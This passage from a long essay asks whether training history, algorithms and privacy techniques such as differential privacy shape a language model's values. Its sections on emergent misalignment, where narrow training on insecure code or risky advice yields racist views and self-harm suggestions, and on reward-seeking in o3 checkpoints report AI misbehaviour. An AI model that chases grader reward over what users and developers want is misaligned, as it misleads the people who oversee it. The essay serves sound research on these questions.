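Here *d* is the number of dimensions of the data, and *r* is an upper limit on the number of directions in which changing an example barely changes its gradient. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, making a small tolerance ten times stricter cuts the bound by a factor of 10,000. Under fairly mild assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example is very unlikely to be a forgery. A developer could still construct one deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues expect that this would require unusual data that an auditor could detect.

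These bounds are compatible with the earlier theorem because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The volume bounds are harder to apply to language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a volume in a continuous space is at best a rough guide to how many forged documents exist.

### Why the argument does not depend on forging

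The identical-weights argument would hold even if forging were impossible. It requires only that training on the same text, in the same order, with the same seed and machine, gives the same weights. Forging is about whether someone could work backward from the weights to a single dataset.

Even if every dataset did lead to unique weights, those weights would identify only the words in the training data and their order, which are the same in the licensed and pirated books. An honest log of either run would therefore pass an audit of the other, and the developer who pirated the books would not need to swap any batches.

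Successful forging would add little to the argument. It would show only that changes to the data make almost no difference to the weights when they leave every gradient nearly the same. If forging failed, that would matter more for legitimacy, because it would help an author prove that a developer had used her book. She would still need records from outside the model to show whether the developer had permission.

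### Whether a value is the model's own

Some philosophers think even perfect duplicates can differ because of their histories. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes.

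Ruth Millikan, who published a similar thought experiment in 1984, defends this conclusion in *On Swampkinds*. She holds that an activity counts as thinking only if it has a purpose, which comes from an evolutionary history that Swampman lacks. She also holds that a thought is about a particular thing only because of the thinker's past dealings with the world. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues rejected theories like hers.

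Millikan nevertheless grants that Swampman starts with exactly Davidson's inner nature and therefore his observable traits. She notes that someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can be induced to play the piano. Similarly, someone who tests one copy of a model can predict what another copy will do, whether or not either has thoughts.

Theories of this kind also give no reason to treat the licensed and pirated models differently. The relevant history in these theories is how a system developed and what it encountered. Both models encountered the same text in the same order, and the same optimiser adjusted their weights in response.

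Theories of moral responsibility come closer to kimty's claim, because some of them concern whether a person's values are truly her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* distinguishes snapshot properties from historical ones. Weight and shape are snapshot properties, because it doesn't matter how an object came to have them. Being a sunburn is a historical property, because a burn from a lamp is not a sunburn even if it looks the same. Being a genuine dollar bill is also historical, because a perfect copy is counterfeit if the government did not authorise it.

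Harry Frankfurt held that a person's responsibility for an action depends on her state of mind when she acts, not on how she came to be that way. In his view, she acts freely if she wholeheartedly identifies with the desires that move her. He thought she could be responsible for what she did even if a manipulator had given her an entirely new character, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

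Alfred Mele argues against this view with the example of Ann and Beth. Someone brainwashes Beth overnight without her knowledge, making her a near psychological duplicate of Ann. The next day the two act in the same way on the same values, but Beth does not seem free in the way Ann is. In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele concludes that two people can be very similar now but differ in responsibility because of how they became that way.

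John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain such cases through ownership. A person comes to own the process behind her actions by seeing that her choices affect the world and accepting that others may hold her responsible. She must reach these beliefs by appropriate means, which excludes brainwashing and trickery. Ishtiyaque Haji instead requires that a person's values be authentic. If adults beat a child until she becomes sweet, her sweetness is not authentic.

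These theories are about what happened to the agent, such as whether she had a chance to assess her values and act against them. Whether the people who wrote the training text consented to its use is a separate matter. Ann's values, for example, would be no less her own if her school had illegally photocopied its textbooks. The theories therefore don't support the argument that a model has its own values if it was built ethically and only implanted values if it wasn't.

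It is also unclear which of these people a model resembles. Beth had values of her own before she was brainwashed, whereas pretraining starts from random numbers. Further training that reverses an existing model's dispositions would be more like what happened to Beth. In a later paper, Mele asks whether responsibility requires a particular kind of history or only the absence of a bad one. He considers imaginary agents who have just come into existence and have never acted. A newly trained model might have nothing bad in its past and still lack the experience that some philosophers require. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* combines Mele's requirement for mature agents with a non-historical account for those just starting out, such as toddlers.

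These disagreements are about how to describe and judge an agent. They don't affect predictions of what it will do, since the example of Ann and Beth assumes that both women act alike. If Beth later returned to her old ways and Ann, in the same circumstances, did not, the two women would have to differ internally. In a model, that difference would be in the weights.

An agent's history can still affect whom we blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Harris, who murdered two boys after a childhood of abuse and cruelty. Learning about his childhood gives people reason to feel ambivalent about blaming him, even if it does not show that he was incapable of acting responsibly. Similarly, a harmful model's history might be a reason to blame its developers.

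Someone could define values so that only dispositions with the right history count. The pirated model might then lack values that the licensed one has, even though both would give users the same answers.

History can also help people predict a model's behaviour when they know little about its weights. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so learning that its training data contained a lot of advice on fraud is a good reason to test how it handles fraud. But if a tester found that the pirated model helped with fraud, the licensed model would do the same.

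## The training algorithm with data and objective held fixed

The training algorithm updates the weights directly at every step, so it could shape a model's values even when the data and the objective stay the same. A model with only two weights is enough to show how.

### One example and many perfect fits

The model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

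Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and label 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is

$$g = (w_1 + w_2 - 2)\,(1,\ 1)$$

The two parts of the gradient are equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from weights (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1). Both models predict exactly 2 for the training example, but for the new inputs (1, −1), the model with weights (1, 1) predicts 0 and the model with weights (2, 0) predicts 2.

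The training example determines only the sum of the weights. The prediction for the new inputs is the difference between the weights. Gradient descent doesn't change that difference here, so each model's prediction for the new inputs is the same after training as before.

Other parts of the procedure can matter too. An optimiser that moved *w*<sub>1</sub> three times as far as *w*<sub>2</sub> at each step would go from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and predict 1 for the new inputs. Weight decay would gradually shrink the difference between the weights, so a long run from (1, −1) would end close to (1, 1). The order of the data can matter if examples conflict. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each label in turn. It ends at 1 if the labels are 0 then 2, but at 0.5 if they are 2 then 0.

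The training procedure has far more room to influence language models, since no training set covers every situation a user might bring up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not determine which one the program learned.

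The training procedure can therefore affect a model's values in principle, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the effect to be good, since the weights (2, 0) are no better than (1, 1).

### Three algorithms on the same preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. They started with SFT, using the same settings on two datasets: WildChat, with about 256,000 training examples from real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, with about 47,000 synthetic instructions and answers.

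Training on WildChat raised the probability that the smallest Llama model, with three billion weights, would take a neutral stance by 0.38 on immigration and 0.73 on abortion. Training on Alpaca barely changed the model's neutrality on immigration but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. With WildChat, the stances came close to their final levels within the first tenth of training.

The content of the data accounts for the direction. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was designed to teach views on immigration, but 62.8% of the WildChat conversations closest in topic to the test questions were neutral, while 61.9% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive.

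Preference optimisation on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, usually changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, though support for climate action rose by as much as 0.27 in one UltraFeedback run. They suspected the datasets were responsible, because the preferred and rejected responses in a pair mostly take the same stance. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answers marked as preferred and others with the opposing answers marked as preferred.

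They compared three algorithms on these pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. It scores the model's responses with a separate reward model, trained on the pairs, and includes the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. DPO uses the written pairs directly and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

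Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response, *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model, compared with its starting point, comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the starting point. It uses the average log-probability per token and demands that the preferred response win by a margin γ:

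$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance on immigration. The WildChat columns are for the smallest Llama model.

| Algorithm | SFT on WildChat, support preferred | SFT on WildChat, opposition preferred | SFT on Alpaca, support preferred | SFT on Alpaca, opposition preferred |
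|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

*Value Drifts* reports DPO's 0.46 as a change in support in its main text, but its appendix lists it as the change in opposition and shows that support fell by 0.06. The main text also says that DPO moves a model only partway toward a preferred stance that was initially rare. This matches the immigration result, but on abortion the same model's probability of opposition rose by 0.90.

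After SFT on WildChat, PPO barely changed the model, SimPO changed it modestly and DPO changed it a lot. This is strong evidence that the choice of algorithm matters to a developer with a fixed set of preference pairs, but weaker evidence about the effect of training procedure, because the algorithms also differ in their objectives and PPO trains on the model's own responses.

Bhatia and colleagues also used different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for PPO and SimPO, a twentyfold difference. They suggest that SimPO's margin kept its changes modest, but varying the margin made little difference to the drift. The smaller learning rate could be part of the explanation. If so, some of the gap between DPO and SimPO comes from the training procedure, but the experiment can't show how much.

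One Alpaca result conflicts with the general conclusion that PPO preserves what a model learned in SFT. When the preferred responses expressed opposition, PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model more than DPO did. The appendix prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, which looks like a copying error, so the result may hold for only one of them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed more drift, but the same penalty applied to the Alpaca-trained models.

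A possible explanation is that PPO can only reward responses the model writes. After SFT on WildChat, a model asked about abortion typically begins by saying it has no personal opinions. If it almost never takes a side, PPO has few opinionated answers to reinforce, whereas DPO trains on opinionated answers from another source. If so, the outcome depends on the starting weights. These count as part of the procedure, but they differ because of the data used in the previous stage.

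### Olmo from stage to stage

Sun and colleagues ranked the values of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 at more stages. They tested the base model, then the model after each of four training stages: SFT on worked-out reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning. The rankings changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Values the team classed as safe, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during instruction SFT and then fell during DPO.

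These results are observational. Ai2 changed the data, the objective and the algorithm together between stages, so the small effect of reinforcement learning might have little to do with the algorithm. Sun and colleagues suspect the effect was small because Ai2 used rewards that a program can check, which do little to favour one value over another.

Some of their additional training runs kept the algorithm the same and changed the data. In one, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a sample of Olmo's preference pairs. As expected, the original labels made the model less safe and the swapped labels made it safer. But the swapped labels had the larger effect, even though the pairs contained the same responses. SFT had already taught the model to be cautious, and increasing that caution was easier than reversing it.

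Another run used pairs in which the preferred response was the more harmless of the two. DPO on these pairs made Olmo less safe, because it learned to write like the preferred responses, and even those were considerably less safe than what it would have written on its own. A developer who looked only at the labels would have predicted that Olmo would become safer. The effect of a dataset on a model's values depends on the dispositions the model already has.

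### Emergent misalignment under different schedules

Research on emergent misalignment tests the effect of procedure more cleanly. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained a language model to answer ordinary requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but also expressed racist and sexist views and suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Other researchers have since produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with data as harmless as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

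Emergent misalignment resembles the two-weight example. Training a model on risky financial advice could produce one that gives bad advice only about money or one that behaves badly in general, and both would fit the training data. If ordinary choices of training procedure could steer a model towards the narrow result, they would have a large effect on its values.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during a run, but kept the data, starting model and loss the same. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in repeated cycles.

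A schedule can make a model look better behaved simply because the model has learned less from the bad data. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other. Such a pair could mean the better-behaved run found a different solution. The biggest difference in alignment score between such runs was small, and it shrank as they used more test questions, so much of it was probably noise. Across most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

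For this model and dataset, the schedule made little difference to values as long as it let the model learn the examples. The experiment did not vary the data order or the type of optimiser. It also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might give more varied results.

The content of the data did matter. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both kinds of answer caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

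The starting model also seems to influence which questions the model answers badly after the narrow training. Across questions, harmlessness scores after that training correlated at about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had never been trained as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores from the model's internal representation of each question before the narrow training.

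Small differences in emergent misalignment are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for identical answers shift substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to make misaligned models behave well almost immediately, but much of that effect came from the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. That suggests the order of training matters, since the same two kinds of example can leave a model in either state depending on which came last.

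### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues propose that narrow training has such broad effects because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain, and is more stable. A model that misbehaves only about money has to learn both the bad behaviour and to limit it to that subject.

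Gradient descent in the two-weight model always ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Large networks don't follow this rule exactly, but if training tends to find nearby solutions, it will tend to find the broad one. That would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little difference between schedules, since changing the step size doesn't change which solution is closer.

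To get the narrow solution, a developer has to make training less likely to produce the broad one. Soligo and colleagues did this by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour. The penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways for a company to protect a model while customers train it on their own data. They used four datasets of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice, and also checked whether the protected model could still learn harmless tasks. One method added the same kind of penalty to the ordinary prediction error. It prevented emergent misalignment, but it also made it harder for the model to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's. The penalty discourages every change in behaviour, good or bad, so it would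 protect whatever values the original model had, including bad ones.

Preventive steering leaves the text and the loss formula alone and changes the model's internal calculations during training. Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be helpful, and averaged the difference between its internal states. This gives an "evil" vector **e**. During training, they added it to the internal state **h** at one layer:

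$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{e}$$

When α is large enough, the vector already supplies the bad behaviour found in the training data, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. Removing the vector after training leaves a better-behaved model. Inoculation prompting works similarly, using an instruction in the training text.

| Method | What it changes | Prevents broad misalignment | Allows harmless learning | Keeps answers coherent |
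|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the original model | Objective | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Internal calculations during training | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Adding random ordinary examples | Data | Partly | Yes | No |
| Adding selected examples | Data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preventive steering is the best evidence here that procedure can shape values while the data stays the same. It worked well in SFT, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task. The steering vector's direction also came from outside the training procedure, because another language model had to judge which responses were evil and which were good. Using the same procedure with a "helpful" vector would presumably produce a less helpful model.

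The best method overall changed the data. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary question-and-answer examples into the harmful dataset and chose those that misaligned models found hard to predict but the aligned model found easy. They scored each example *d* by the relative gap between the two losses:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

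An answer with a loss of 1.5 for misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned model scores about 0.5. The score includes a small number, ε, that stops very easy examples from dominating. Refusals were also removed because they had ranked highly but made the trained model less coherent. A broadly misaligned model predicts the selected answers badly, so it no longer fits the whole training set. Including these answers is like adding a second training example with inputs (1, −1) in the two-weight example, after which only one pair of weights fits.

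### Sixty runs from the same model

Chance can have a large effect when the data and the reward leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with two billion weights, on 2,400 prompts mostly about the model itself, such as whether it was conscious. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. After each answer, Zhong asked it to choose its own reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria. Training then made the higher-rated answers more likely.

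Zhong ran this experiment 60 times with different random seeds, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One resulting model claimed human-like feelings, another said it loved the universe, another was loyal to the Party, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always gave its name as Qwen3.5 and said it had no feelings. Afterwards, some versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China.

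Some of this variety is superficial. Many of the trained models answered yes to any question, so a claim to be conscious may mean little. Zhong presents the work as a toy project. Because each model rated itself, its standard could change during training, and two runs that began with the same reward rule could soon reward different things. Each run also trained on its own answers, so the prompts were the only training data the runs shared.

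Even so, Zhong changed only the seed between runs with the same wording, and the resulting models behaved very differently. Chance events early in a run could explain this. If a few cheerful answers happen to get a high rating, training produces more of them, and the model may come to rate cheerfulness more highly. But a seed has no moral content, so this kind of procedural change alters a model's dispositions without making them better or worse on average.

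### What reinforcement learning selects

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward stays fixed, but the starting point still matters. Consider a model that answers in one of two ways, A and B, and starts by choosing A with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. In an idealised version of training, its probability of choosing A after *t* steps satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \eta\, t\,(r_A - r_B)$$

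where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the rewards. Suppose A earns 0.1 more than B and η is 1. A model that starts by choosing A 10% of the time will choose it about 69% of the time after 30 steps. One that starts at 1% will reach only about 17%. The rewards, algorithm and number of steps are the same, but the two models have different habits when training stops. If A and B earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their shares where they started.

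Real algorithms can exaggerate the advantage of behaviours that are already common, because a model has to try something before training can reward it. The research group Geodesic illustrates this "rich-get-richer" pattern in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. Geodesic argues for paying more attention to the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning, which depends on its pretraining and early supervised fine-tuning. Much of what looks like an effect of reinforcement learning may therefore come from earlier data.

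In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. They aim to replace arguments about which training pressures matter with quantities that can be measured and compared, and they tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute will favour strategies that work across many tasks.

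Seeking reward for its own sake is one such strategy. A model might learn a separate habit for each kind of task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against task variety, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking comes to dominate from those where it doesn't. However, making the tasks more varied changes the data, so this effect isn't purely due to the training procedure.

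Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, for reward-seeking. They trained each version on synthetic documents stating that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can make reward-seeking more common as training continues.

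A longer run changes the procedure, but it usually also adds tasks and rewarded answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the algorithm from the data. The effect may also be specific to certain models. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in their data, rewards and state at the start of reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain the different results.

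## Privacy techniques and what they do to values

Developers use privacy techniques to protect the people whose messages, medical notes or photographs are in the training data. Some of these techniques change the updates to a model's weights and could therefore shape its values. Others are designed to produce the same updates as ordinary training.

### Encrypted and federated training

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The owner encrypts the data, a cloud company runs the training program without being able to read the data, and the owner decrypts the result. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations compute a result from their combined data without showing their data to each other.

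Secure aggregation applies the same idea to updates from many devices. Suppose two phones have updates of 3 and 5, and they agree on a secret random number, 40. The first phone adds 40 to its update and sends 43, and the second subtracts 40 and sends −35. The server adds the two messages and gets 8, the correct total, without learning either phone's update.

If these calculations are exact, the weights are the same as in ordinary training on the same data, so the encryption cannot affect the model's values. Real systems round numbers, and some replace difficult functions with simpler approximations. This can change the weights slightly, but it is no more likely to make a model care about privacy than any other rounding error.

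In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed weights to a server, which averages them. If every device starts from the same weights and takes one training step, and the server counts each device in proportion to how much data it has, the result matches an ordinary step on the pooled data. But devices often take several steps before reporting, and then the result can differ.

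Suppose a model has one weight, *w*. The first phone's loss is ½*w*², which is lowest at 0, and the second phone's is ³⁄₂(*w* − 2)², which is lowest at 2. Training on the pooled data ends at 1.5, because the second phone's gradient is three times as large at the same distance from its minimum. If each phone instead trains until its own loss is lowest, they send back 0 and 2, and federated averaging counts these equally, giving 1. Counting them equally could improve the model's values or make them worse, depending on what is on the phones.

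Differential privacy (DP) changes the updates on purpose.

| Technique | What it hides | Effect on the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The data, from whoever runs the computer | None, apart from approximations |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's data, from the other parties | None, apart from rounding |
| Secure aggregation | Each device's update, from the server | None, apart from rounding |
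| Federated learning | The raw data, from the server | Averages them after local training |
| Differential privacy | Whether the data included a given record, from anyone who has the model | Limits each record's influence and adds noise |

### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced DP in 2006 as a way to publish statistics from a database without exposing anyone in it. Applied to training, the definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

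$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The term δ, usually tiny, allows for some chance that the limit set by ε fails. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP.

Training produces a model's weights, so *S* could be all the weights that would make the model dishonest. Suppose training without a certain blog post has a 10% chance of producing a dishonest model. Under pure DP with ε = 0.1, adding the post can raise that chance to about 11% at most. The same limit applies to every other disposition, good or bad.

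Most developers who train models this way use DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, giving every record the same chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> for each record.
3. It clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a limit *C* to exactly *C* without changing their direction.
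4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* in every direction.
5. It divides the total by the expected batch size *B* and updates the weights as usual.

As a formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by no more than *C*, and the noise helps hide a change of that size. Each step loses a little privacy, so the developer calculates the total loss for the whole run and chooses σ to keep it within the intended ε.

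*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used DP-SGD for the entire pretraining of a language model with one billion weights. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, and σ was 0.61. In any one direction, a single sequence could push by at most *C*, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61*C*. If 1% of the batch pushed in the same direction, their combined push could reach about 5,200*C*, while the noise would be no larger.

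### How clipping changes the direction of a step

Suppose a batch contains ten records. One pushes a weight by −10 and the other nine push it by +1 each. The sum is −1, so the weight moves in the lone record's direction. Clipping limits each push to a size of 1, which shrinks the lone record's push to −1. The sum becomes +8, and the weight moves the other way.

After clipping, the sum depends mostly on how many records push in each direction, rather than how strongly each one pushes. This also protects the lone record, because removing it changes the clipped sum only from +8 to +9, compared with −1 to +9 for the unclipped sum.

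The clipped sum only approximates a count of the records on each side, because clipping doesn't enlarge small gradients. If the nine records had contributed +0.1 each, the clipped sum would have been −0.1, and the lone record would still have determined its sign.

The effect of clipping depends on whether developers clip each record's gradient or the gradient of the whole batch, a distinction *DataGuard* (2026) makes. Clipping the whole batch at 1 would leave the sum of −1 unchanged, since it is already within the limit. Developers routinely clip whole batches to keep training stable, which can shorten a step but not reverse it.

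*Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) defines clipping bias as how much clipping shifts the expected update before any noise is added. In the example, the expected update shifts from −1 to +8. When gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, clipping doesn't skew the direction in this way. Some researchers therefore add noise to each gradient before clipping it, to make the spread more symmetric.

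A record tends to have a large gradient when the model predicts it badly, which can happen with any unusual text. Clipping can therefore reduce the influence of a racist rant among nine polite letters, which helps the model's values, or of an engineer's warning about a bridge among nine reassuring press releases, which hurts them.

### Values that many records share

The DP guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. Take a dataset *D*<sub>0</sub> and change one record at a time, producing *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *D*<sub>k</sub>. Under pure DP, the limit applies to each change in turn:

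$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k) \in S]$$

A group of *k* records can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of up to *e*<sup>kε</sup>. If ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.11 for one record, 2.7 for ten and about 22,000 for a hundred. Suppose the chance of a cruel model is 1 in 1,000 without a group of records. Adding the group could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000 if it has ten records. If it has a hundred, the upper bound is 22, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so DP no longer limits how likely a cruel model could become.

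DP therefore limits how much a model learns from values that only a few records express, but has little effect on values that many records share. If a model were trained on newspapers from a town where nearly everyone defended slavery, DP would do little to stop it from learning that view, but could keep it from learning much from the town's few abolitionists.

The limit also depends on what counts as a record. Sinha and colleagues guarantee an ε of at most 2 per sequence, so one sequence can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to 7.4, plus a δ term. They sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate record. For seven copies, the factor rises to about 1.2 million, and the δ term grows as well. An author whose work fills hundreds of sequences has even less protection, and so could influence the model more.

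These factors are upper limits, so they don't show how much DP reduces learning from rare material in practice. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), using invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the facts for 15 passes through the data and varied how often each fact appeared. Without DP, the model could recall facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to recall it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times.

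The test used a small set of artificial facts, and DP works best with very large datasets, so these thresholds may not apply to pretraining. A value can also appear in far more documents than an obscure fact, because people express it in many different words and situations. The experiment still supports the prediction that a private model needs more repetition to learn the same thing.

VaultGemma's test scores are consistent with this. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The scores were much closer on a multiple-choice test of social common sense, at 46% and 49%. A great many documents share common sense about how people react. The comparison is rough, though, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions and the two models had different training recipes.

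Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models make more false statements, rather than just omitting what they failed to learn. When asked to write encyclopedia articles about recent AI topics, VaultGemma got 43% of its claims right and Gemma 3 got 52%. The researchers attribute this partly to DP spreading a model's predictions over more possible next words, as it did in their fine-tuning experiments. The lower accuracy doesn't show that the private model is more willing to deceive. If DP also spreads out a model's answers to value-laden questions, the model might take sides less consistently, but that would need to be tested separately.

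### Minority groups and stereotypes

Researchers noticed early on that DP lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained image and text classifiers with and without DP-SGD. A gender classifier was much less accurate on Black faces than on white faces, and DP widened the gap. They attribute such gaps to clipping and noise, which reduce accuracy most for groups that are rare in the data or harder to learn.

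The same mechanism that affects accuracy on faces could also affect which attitudes a language model learns. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They measured how often it gave a higher probability to a stereotype about race or religion than to the opposite statement. They also compared how toxic its writing was after prompts about women and prompts about men.

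| Model | Preferred the stereotype | Extra toxicity after prompts about women |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 0.018 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 3 | 60.1% | 0.052 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 10 | 58.4% | 0.079 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 20 | 58.2% | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 57.3% | 0.016 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made the model slightly less inclined to stereotype, and the stricter the DP, the less fine-tuning changed the model. This explains the scores for race and religion. Limiting the change would have been an advantage if the new data had been worse than the old.

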